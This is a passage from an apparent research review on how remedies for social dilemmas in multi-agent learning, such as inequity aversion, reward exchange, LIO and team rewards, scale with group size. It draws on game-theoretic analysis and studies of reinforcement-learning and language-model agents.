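When a and α are both 0, the condition for free riders matches the threshold in the appendix by Hughes and colleagues, where guilt sustains cooperation in a very large group only while the share of cooperators is above 1/β. (The symbols here follow their main text, with α for envy and β for guilt. The appendix swaps them.) Here a is 0 because an agent gets nothing back from its own restraint within a short horizon, and α is 0 because the agents have guilt but no envy. Since the share cannot exceed 1, β must be above 1, which is outside Fehr and Schmidt's range. At the total weight of about 1.4 from the earlier example, the required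 share is roughly 70 per cent, or 4 agents out of 5, 35 out of 50 and 350 out of 500.

A large group is less likely than a small one to reach the same share of cooperators by luck. Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt can resolve a dilemma if the first behaviour that agents learn produces several cooperators, as they believe happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest. If each agent independently cooperates half the time early in training, the chance that at least 4 out of 5 cooperate at once is 19 per cent, but the chance that at least 35 out of 50 do is only 0.3 per cent. If each agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time, the chances are 74 and 97 per cent. A large group therefore follows its members' early tendency more reliably, whether that tendency is good or bad.

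### Fines and payments

Envy can sustain cooperation by leading a single agent to punish free riders, but this becomes harder as the group grows. Fehr and Schmidt's limit on how much a lone enforcer can give up for each unit it takes from a free rider, α/((N − 1)(1 + α)), falls with group size. With α = 4, it is 0.2 in a group of 5, 0.016 in a group of 50 and 0.0016 in a group of 500. An agent using the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest gives up 0.02 per unit, which is within the limit for 5 agents but above it for 50.

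A fine reduces only one of the N − 1 gaps that an enforcer cares about, and giving up reward to impose it leaves the enforcer further behind everyone else. A stronger envy weight helps little, because the reward an enforcer will give up per unit of fine always stays below 1/(N − 1). At the beam's ratio of reward given up to fine imposed, a lone enforcer has no incentive to fine anyone in a group of more than 50.

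Several enforcers can share the cost of punishment. Fehr and Schmidt's general condition implies that, with α = 4, β = 0.8 and a = 0.4, a group of 50 needs 11 enforcers and a group of 500 needs 480. These figures come from a one-shot game, so they don't show how many envious agents a larger version of Harvest would need, but they are a reason for caution about the 2018 result that one in five was enough.

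Payments between agents run into a similar problem when k is fixed. An agent gains a when another agent gives, so it would pay at most a for this, while the giver needs at least 1 − a. With k = 2, covering that payment takes 2 agents in a group of 5, 24 in a group of 50 and 249 in a group of 500, and each would rather let the others pay. If a is instead fixed at 0.4, two agents are enough at any group size.

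A binding contract avoids this difficulty because it only has to take more than 1 − a from any agent that keeps its unit, and 1 − a is always below 1. If k stayed at 2, a penalty of 0.7 would work for 5 agents but fail for 50, whereas a penalty of 1 would work for any number. Somebody would still have to check what each of 500 agents did. A planner that rewards giving instead must give each agent slightly more than 1 − a. With k = 2, the total reward is about 60 per cent of what the group gains by cooperating when there are 5 agents, and it rises to nearly all of that gain as the group grows.

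### Who affects whom

In the public goods game, every contribution benefits all agents equally. Willis and colleagues also studied games where it doesn't, by placing the players on a network and letting linked players play a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the basic two-player version, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives its partner 3. They compared four networks:

- In a one-way ring, each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour.
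- In a ring with fading effects, everyone affects everyone, but the effect halves with each step along the ring.
- In a fully connected group, the benefit of cooperating spreads equally over all the other players.
- In the "tycoon" network, one player plays with all the others, who don't play with one another.

If all the players must exchange the same share with everyone, the four networks have the same self-interest level, 3/(N + 2). It falls from 0.43 with 5 players to 0.006 with 500. The networks differ once each player can choose how much to transfer to whom. The table gives the largest share that every player can then keep, calculated from the paper's formulas and the rules of the games:

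| Network | 5 players | 50 players | 500 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ring with fading effects | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Fully connected | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Tycoon | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

In the one-way ring, a player transfers a quarter of its reward to the one neighbour whose cooperation benefits it. When effects fade with distance, a player needs to transfer reward only to its two nearest neighbours, because players further away have neighbours of their own to motivate them. In the fully connected group, each player gets only a tiny part of the benefit when another cooperates, so it has little reason to offer much in return. Choosing recipients carefully doesn't reduce the total that players must transfer.

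The tycoon network shows that a low average number of links per player isn't enough. In a group of 500, the tycoon has to give each of the other 499 players a stake in its reward, even though each of them has only one link. Sharing with a few neighbours, as in the method Yi and colleagues tested on traffic lights, suits the two rings much better than the other two networks.

Equal sharing has a further weakness in games that need a division of labour. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game where the group does best if exactly two cooperate. Reward exchange with s = 0.6 makes each of the three possible arrangements an equilibrium, but because it applies equally to all players, it doesn't determine which one should defect. If the players agree on roles beforehand, unequal transfers can make those roles dominant, though some players can then keep only 27 per cent of their reward.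 In Cleanup, somebody similarly has to decide who cleans.

Computing the best transfers quickly becomes impractical as the group grows. Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a list of constraints. Each of the N players must prefer cooperation for all 2^(N − 1) combinations of the others' choices, which makes N × 2^(N − 1) constraints. On a laptop, the program took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17. The time roughly tripled with each added player, and at that rate 30 players would take about four years. Storing the payoffs for 30 players alone requires around 30 billion numbers. Regular networks like the four above avoid this computation because they can be solved by hand.

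### Taking a little too much

Apt and Schäfer find that in the tragedy of the commons, no finite weight on the group's total payoff makes the best outcome an equilibrium. This is because, at that outcome, taking slightly more than a fair share barely reduces the group's total but still increases the agent's own payoff.

A simple model shows how much reward exchange can achieve. Suppose each agent decides how much of a resource to take, and each unit is worth 1 − X, where X is the total that all the agents take. The group earns most when X is ½. With reward exchange, the agents reach an equilibrium at

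X = sN/(1 + sN).

The group's earnings, as a percentage of the best possible, are then:

| Agents | Selfish, s = 1 | s = 0.4 | s = 2/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| 50 | 8% | 18% | 89% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 2% | 89% |

A share that works well for 5 agents is nearly useless for 500. Enlarging the resource in proportion to the group wouldn't change these percentages, because each extra unit would still harm everyone. If the resource were divided into separate pools with five users each, the first row would apply to every agent.

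### Learning agents in growing groups

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for these thresholds by experiment, using games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of learning agents. In Commons Harvest, its version of Harvest, agents pick apples from six patches. The researchers trained one selfish agent alone, then added others one at a time until there were seven, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

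With two to four agents, the agents kept the orchard in good condition in all five runs. With five to seven, they quickly ate everything and the total reward collapsed. Willis and colleagues explain that an agent gets the whole value of an apple it picks, while the group shares the later loss. As the group grows, each agent bears a smaller part of that loss, as in the simple commons model.

But the orchard stayed the same size, so each added agent also left fewer apples per agent and made it easier to strip a patch by accident. Stronger evidence that incentives mattered comes from the next stage, in which the researchers kept all seven agents and gradually lowered the share of reward that each could keep. The average total reward over five runs was:

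| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

They estimated the self-interest level as the largest share at which the total was not significantly worse than the best total. The estimate was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of Cleanup. At a share of 0.29, an agent's own reward counts two and a half times as much as any other agent's.

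The gap between the two games is less certain than these ranges suggest. In Clean Up, the result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, which counted as worse only because the cut-off was 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same range. The estimates also depend on where training begins. Agents that had already learned to be selfish needed this much sharing to cooperate, but agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate even when they kept a slightly larger share.

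In one recorded run of Clean Up, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full-time, picking no apples and earning its reward from the others' shares.

Cooperation among selfish agents did not collapse in Clean Up as the group grew, but the researchers scaled the growth of apples and pollution with the number of agents to keep the incentives similar. The result therefore doesn't show that larger groups still cooperate when the river and orchard stay the same.

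Both estimates also come from groups of seven, so they can't show how the self-interest level changes with group size. In the public goods game, a level of 0.29 with seven agents would mean a k of about 2. With 50 agents, the level would drop to 0.04 if k stayed the same, but remain at 0.29 if the per-capita return stayed the same.

Even with reward exchange, the seven agents in Commons Harvest earned less than one agent had earned alone. With a full team reward, they would all have earned more if one had followed the lone agent's policy while the other six stood in a corner. They had an incentive to do this but never learned to.

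A third game, Externality Mushrooms, shows even more clearly that agents can fail to learn to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, split equally among the group. Eating either kind makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. In a group of two, a green mushroom immediately earns the eater 1, as much as a red one, but in a group of five it earns only 0.4. Agents that started training in a group of five ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time learned to eat green ones, and reward exchange brought no further improvement.

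## How group size changes learning, observation and computation

As the mushroom game shows, agents can fail to cooperate even when they have an incentive to. As a group grows, agents may find it harder to tell which of their actions earn reward, to observe the information a remedy requires, or to finish the calculations in time. Researchers have made conflicting claims about which remedies avoid these problems.

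### The dispute over scaling

Hughes and colleagues argued that inequity aversion scales more easily than methods that model other agents, but also wrote that its weaknesses will probably require a hybrid approach "at scale". They were more pessimistic about a team reward. In their appendix, they warned that it rewards agents for events they did not cause, and that this gets worse as the group grows. They added that a designer may not have access to the group's total reward, for example for privacy reasons. But inequity aversion needs every agent's individual reward, which is even more private than the total.

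Yang and colleagues also rejected a team reward, partly because it "does not scale easily to large populations". They wrote that LIO scales well because a giver's work grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Their evidence was the five-agent version of Escape Room.

Gemp and colleagues consider LIO difficult to scale because each agent needs every other agent's policy, incentive function and return. They are equally critical of the exact version of their own method, D3C, because an agent may have to differentiate through every other agent's loss. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the exact version with trial and error, which only requires agents to broadcast their rewards.

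Yang's group was counting calculations, while Gemp's group was asking whether agents could get the information. Both can be right.

### Counting the signals

With inequity aversion, D3C or LIO, each agent has to compare itself with every other agent, or share reward with it. That takes N − 1 signals per agent and N(N − 1) in the whole group:

| | 5 agents | 50 agents | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
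| Signals per agent | 4 | 49 | 499 |
| Signals in the group | 20 | 2,450 | 249,500 |

LIO's computation therefore grows linearly with group size for each agent that gives rewards. But if every agent gives them, the group's total computation grows with the square of its size, as it does for the other two methods.

The two methods differ mainly in how much computation each signal takes. In inequity aversion, a signal is one number, from which the agent subtracts its own. An episode of 1,000 steps with 500 agents needs about 250 million of these numbers, or roughly a gigabyte of data, which a simulation can handle. In LIO, a signal is a derivative calculated through the recipient's policy update. Even a small policy network has thousands of adjustable numbers, so calculating the derivative takes thousands of times as much work as a subtraction. If LIO agents can't see one another's policies,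 each agent in a group of 500 also has to fit 499 models of the others. On computation, Hughes and colleagues were right that inequity aversion scales more easily.

A central computer can further reduce the work that inequity aversion requires. Each agent reports its smoothed reward once, and the computer sorts the reports and keeps a running total. Suppose three agents have rewards of 1, 2 and 6. The two higher rewards add up to 8. Subtracting the lowest reward twice leaves 6, so the lowest agent's average shortfall is 3, the same as from separate comparisons. A group of 500 needs 500 reports and 1,000 numbers in reply, one shortfall and one lead for each agent. Gemp's group warns that a central coordinator is a single point of failure and that its task can become intractable in a large population. The computer here is a single point of failure, but it can sort 500 numbers in almost no time.

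Mean-field methods go further and let each agent respond to the average of the others instead of to each one separately. Prosocial weighting loses nothing from this, because its formula uses only the average. Inequity aversion compares the agent with each of the others, so averaging can lose a lot of the information it needs. Suppose an agent has a smoothed reward of 5, half of the others have 0 and the rest have 10. The others' average is also 5, so comparing the agent with that average gives no penalty. Comparing it with each agent separately gives an average lead of 2.5 and an average shortfall of 2.5, so with α = 5 and β = 0.05 the penalty is about 12.6.

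An agent's neural network can also be built for a fixed group size. LIO's incentive network takes the other agents' actions as inputs. If each agent has 8 possible actions, with one input for each, the network needs 32 inputs for them in a group of 5 and 3,992 in a group of 500. A network designed for the smaller group can't run in the larger one without changes.

D3C could avoid most of its communication by sharing rewards at random, which Gemp and colleagues suggest but did not test. An agent would pass each reward to a single recipient, chosen with a probability equal to that recipient's share, instead of dividing it among everyone. Each recipient would still get the same amount on average. A group of 500 would need at most 500 transfers per step, but rewards would arrive less often and in larger amounts, which makes them harder to learn from.

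Listing every joint outcome becomes impossible at much smaller group sizes. In Gemp's ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player decides separately whether to cooperate with each of the other nine. A full payoff table would need 2⁹⁰ entries, about 10²⁷, so the researchers calculated the payoffs with a formula instead.

### Noise from everyone else's rewards

A team reward needs very little communication, but it is noisier in larger groups. In the public goods game with k = 2, an agent that gives raises the group's total by 1. If each of the others gives at random half the time, their choices also make the total vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(N − 1). This is 1 in a group of 5 and about 11 in a group of 500.

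To learn that giving is better, an agent has to try both actions often enough for the difference to show up. Suppose it needs a difference of two standard errors. With a team reward, it must then try each action 2(N − 1) times. A selfish agent, which learns from its own payoff, has a much easier task:

| Agents | Trials to learn that giving helps the group | Trials to learn that keeping pays |
|---|---|---|
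| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 98 | 1 |
| 500 | 998 | 1 |

With k fixed, selfishness gets easier to learn as the group grows, because each other agent has less effect on the agent's own payoff. If the per-capita return is instead fixed at 0.4, a selfish agent needs 44 trials in a group of 50 and 444 in a group of 500, still fewer than an agent with a team reward needs.

These figures assume that the others act independently. If their rewards rise and fall together, as they may when all of them depend on the same river, the variations don't average out. In the extreme case where all the others make the same choice as one another in each trial, an agent with a team reward needs 2(N − 1)² trials of each action, or about 498,000 in a group of 500. Agents need fewer trials if they can predict part of the variation from what they observe.

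Inequity aversion is fairly robust to some of this noise. When an agent that is ahead of everyone eats an apple, its lead over each of the others rises by 1, so its guilt penalty rises by β whatever the size of the group. The penalty is also an average over the other agents, so random variation in their rewards matters less in a larger group. An agent can therefore learn from guilt not to eat too much, even in a large group.

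Guilt is less effective at teaching an agent to clean. Suppose cleaning lets the other agents eat 2 more apples in total. The cleaner's average lead over them falls by 0.5 in a group of 5 but by only 0.004 in a group of 500. The noise also shrinks as the group grows, but more slowly, so the number of trials needed again rises in proportion to N − 1. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where agents depend on this change in their lead.

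D3C's trial-and-error rule has a similar problem. Each trial changes all N of an agent's shares but gives only one result, which reveals much less about each share when N is 500 than when it is 5. The number of trials needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to N. The other agents run their own trials at the same time, which makes it harder to tell whose change caused the result.

### Many agents learning at once

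Agents explore by sometimes taking a random action. If each agent does so on 5 per cent of steps, the chance that none of the others is exploring on a given step is 81 per cent in a group of 5, 8 per cent in a group of 50 and almost zero in a group of 500. This matters most when cooperation requires every agent to take part. In open Harvest, where one agent can ruin a patch, an agent in a large group would almost never experience what happens when all the others hold back from harvesting.

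Learned incentives add another source of change, because in LIO an agent's reward depends on the incentive functions of the other N − 1 agents, all of which change after every update. Yang and colleagues leave open how to analyse agents that learn incentives and policies at the same time.

A designer can reduce the training burden by giving all the agents the same network. The designer then trains one network instead of 500, and it learns from every agent's experience. But agents with the same network and the same view behave alike, which makes it harder for them to divide the work in Cleanup unless the network also receives a label identifying each agent. Separate owners would also have to agree to share a network.

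Fast simulators such as SocialJax shorten the time needed to collect experience, but they don't reduce how much experience agents need. In the public goods example, an agent with a team reward needs about 125 times as many trials in a group of 500 as in a group of 5. To finish in the same time, a simulator would have to run trials about 125 times as fast, and each trial would also take more computation because it has more agents.

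### Mixed populations and lone punishers

Hughes and colleagues list the mix of agents as one more setting that a designer must choose. If each agent can be selfish, guilty or envious, there are 21 possible mixes in a group of 5, 1,326 in a group of 50 and 125,751 in a group of 500. A designer can instead test proportions in steps of 20 per cent, which leaves 21 mixes at any of these sizes, but each test takes longer in a larger group. Games in which agents have different abilities or positions are harder, because it also matters which agent has which preference.

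A more basic problem is that a lone punisher has limited time. Suppose that an envious agent in Harvest lands one fine every ten steps, or 100 per episode. If it faces 4 defectors, each receives 25 fines, enough to cancel the reward from 1,250 apples. If it faces 499, each is fined about once in five episodes, which cancels the reward from only 10 apples per episode on average. An agent fined so rarely will have trouble learning which behavior led to the fine. The punisher also sees only the 15 × 15 squares around it, so in a larger orchard most defectors would be out of view.

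More punishers could share the work of policing. Hughes and colleagues suggest that punishers have a reason not to fine one another, since the target might retaliate. If so, several could work in the same orchard without wasting many fines on each other.

### The largest groups tested

For each remedy, the table lists the largest group tested in the experiments covered here. It leaves out larger populations from which only a few agents played at a time, such as McKee and colleagues' 30 agents, who played in groups of five.

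| Remedy | Largest group | What an agent or its designer must observe | Work per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | 12 (Escape Room) | Every agent's smoothed reward | N − 1 comparisons |
| Inequity aversion with estimated rewards | 12 (Escape Room) | Everyone's observations and actions during training | N − 1 runs of a reward model |
| Social value orientation | 10 (Harvest) | The others' average reward | One ratio |
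| Reward exchange with equal shares | 7 (Commons Harvest, Clean Up) | The others' total reward | One weighted sum |
| Team reward | 168 (bar problem) | The group's total reward | None beyond learning |
| Difference reward | 168 (bar problem) | The agent's own effect on the total | One "what if" calculation |
| D3C | 10 (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Every agent's reward | N shares to learn |
| Learned sharing with neighbours | 50 (Jungle) | Neighbours' observations and rewards | One share per neighbour |
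| Gifts as an action | 10 (Harvest) | Nothing extra | One more action |
| LIO | 5 by its developers (Escape Room) | Everyone's actions, and their policies or models of them | N − 1 derivatives |
| MATE and DRIVE | 12 (Harvest) | Messages from agents in view | One exchange per neighbour |
| Learned reward model (MARP) | 5 (Harvest) | Whole episodes, for the outside judge | One prediction per step |

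The largest groups played the simplest game, the bar problem. Each of the 168 agents only had to choose a night, and the result followed immediately, so the experiments tested credit assignment among many agents but not over time. Learned sharing with neighbours did well with 50 agents in a multi-step game, with each agent sharing with only three others. No experiment in the table tests inequity aversion with more than 12 agents.

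### Hundreds of language-model agents

Recent work with language models has studied much larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of queries by asking for each strategy once, before play, instead of querying the model in every round. The model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, and the programs played one another for 20 rounds. The researchers told the models to serve either the group ("Collective") or themselves ("Selfish"), and collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

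The programs played three games. One was the public goods game with k = 2. In the collective risk game, every player received 2 if at least half of the group contributed 1 each. In the common pool game, players drew on a stock that regrew, and a defector took twice as much as a cooperator. Players were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

To find out which strategies would spread, the researchers simulated 512 users, each with an agent that played four games per generation in random groups. Each user then compared its result with that of one other user and might adopt the other's model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if the two had done equally well and rose to 73 per cent for the largest possible gap. The table shows averages over 100 runs after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest total the game allows and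 100 per cent at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In groups of 64, selfish agents took over and welfare was low in all three games, but in groups of 4, many Collective agents survived in the public goods and common pool games. Willis and colleagues attribute this to selection between groups. If 40 per cent of the population is Collective, a Collective agent has about a 6 per cent chance of having only Collective partners in a group of 4, and practically no chance in a group of 64. All-Collective groups do very well, so other users copy their members.

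These results show the effect of group size under imitation, and they don't test a remedy. They also combine two changes, because larger groups weakened the incentive to cooperate in all three games:

- In the public goods game, the per-capita return fell from 0.5 in groups of 4 to 0.03 in groups of 64.
- In the collective risk game, a contribution helps only if it brings the group up to the threshold. If the others contribute half the time, the chance of this is 38 per cent in a group of 4 and 10 per cent in a group of 64.
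- In the common pool game, one defector at full stock reduces the next round's stock by 16 per cent in a group of 4 and by 0.8 per cent in a group of 64.

The results therefore don't show how groups of 64 would have done if the incentive had stayed the same.

In a separate test that came closer to testing a remedy, the researchers fixed the share of Collective agents, with no copying, and tried groups of up to 256. In the common pool game, groups consisting only of Claude's or GPT's Collective strategies had high welfare at every size. Gemini's had good welfare in groups of 4 but only about 50 per cent in groups of 64. An instruction to serve the group can therefore work among hundreds of agents if all of them receive it, though this depends on the model. The agents did not learn from rewards, so the test gives no evidence about how reinforcement learners would respond to a prosocial reward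 in groups of that size.

### Group size and population size

Even in a large population, each interaction may involve only a few agents, and that number often matters more than the population's size. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived conditions under which self-interested reinforcement learners keep cooperating without any intrinsic reward. One of their games is a public goods game with a multiplier of 2.8 when the environment is prosperous and 1.2 when it is degraded. Each defector makes the environment more likely to degrade, and it recovers only when everyone in the group cooperates.

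If k₁ is the multiplier in the prosperous state and k₂ the multiplier in the degraded one, cooperation is stable only if

N < k₁ + γ(k₁ − k₂).

With γ = 0.999, the right-hand side is about 4.4, so groups of up to four can keep cooperating. The reason is that defecting saves the cost of contributing now but may reduce everyone's payoff in the next round. If giving costs 1, a lone defector faces this choice:

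| Group size | Immediate gain from defecting | Expected loss in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The gain from defecting rises with group size because a contributor gets back less of what it gives. The loss from defecting falls because one defector among many is less likely to degrade the environment. Geng and colleagues simulated a population of 105 agents playing in smaller groups. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common in larger ones. The condition doesn't depend on population size. As in the ordinary public goods game, the limit on group size would disappear if both multipliers grew in proportion to the group.

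Geng's group also found that two agents who began a Stag Hunt by defecting switched to cooperation sooner when they learned from smaller batches of experience. Smaller batches make updates noisier. The random variation in an update shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 16 gives twice as much variation as a batch of 64. The extra variation can push agents out of either a bad equilibrium or a good one, but in this game it pushed them out of the good one less often. This supports the argument that more randomness can free agents from a poor outcome, though only when cooperation is also stable.

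The same paper tested reputation in a population of 100 agents that met in pairs. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Cooperation is stable if γq is above 1/5, where q is the chance that an agent can see its partner's reputation. This condition doesn't depend on population size either, as long as information about reputations still reaches everyone. In the simulation, agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate with partners who had a good reputation. The researchers had made the task easier by fixing part of the strategy in advance, so that agents always defected against partners with a bad reputation. These experiments test reputation and smaller groups as remedies for selfish learning, and none of them adds an intrinsic reward.

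*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) separated population size from group size more directly. The researchers ran 3,950 games with five language models, always in groups of six. Each player had 40 units and could contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, all players risked losing everything they had kept. The researchers then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if users copied agents that earned more.

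Increasing the population from six to 30 led to more cooperation. In the population of six, which forms a single group, the calculation favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In the population of 30, from which groups of six formed at random, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, as long as the risk was moderate or high.

The payoffs explain the reversal. Suppose a group that misses the target loses everything with probability 0.9. If five players contribute 20 and one contributes 18, the pool reaches only 118 and misses the target. The low contributor's expected payoff is then 2.2, the highest in its group, and the others' is 2. But in a group where all six contribute 20, each keeps 20. Agents in a population of 30 can copy players from these successful groups, while in a population of six the only other players belong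 to the same group. Like Willis and colleagues' simulation, this work tests which behaviour spreads rather than testing a remedy.

### Number of neighbours

The number of different partners an agent meets also affects cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 deep Q-learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping the population the same while changing which agents could meet. In networks with links placed at random, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the probability of a link between two agents exceeded 0.2 (about six neighbours per agent on average).

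Son and colleagues explain that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same kind of opponent twice in a row. It therefore has less reason to cooperate now in the hope of cooperation later, much as if it cared less about the future. But networks with more links also have shorter paths between agents, so either the extra neighbours or the shorter paths could explain the defection. In another set of networks, the researchers kept the average at four neighbours and changed only how the links were arranged. Shorter paths still went with more defection, which they attribute to defection spreading faster between agents.

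Agents could also choose their partners from the whole population. They saw a partner's previous action and, in some runs, its identity. Mutual cooperation spread when agents saw only the action, but fell below 30 per cent when they also saw the identity. Defectors only had to learn how to exploit the partner they had chosen, while a popular cooperator had to learn how to respond to each of the many agents that chose it. When agents saw five or ten of their partner's past actions, knowing its identity no longer made a significant difference. Giving agents more information about one another can therefore make learning harder. The experiments tested partner choice as a remedy at only one population size and without changing the rewards.

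Frequent changes of partner caused similar trouble among language models in *CoopEval*, in which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to make cooperation rational for selfish agents. Without any such mechanism, all six models defected. Repeated play encouraged cooperation, but much less when partners varied. Binding contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates their decision to it, and its actions depend on which players delegate. The players know its rules in advance. For example, it can promise to cooperate on their behalf if everyone delegates, but not otherwise. Both mechanisms are remedies, but the comparison included no game with more than three players.
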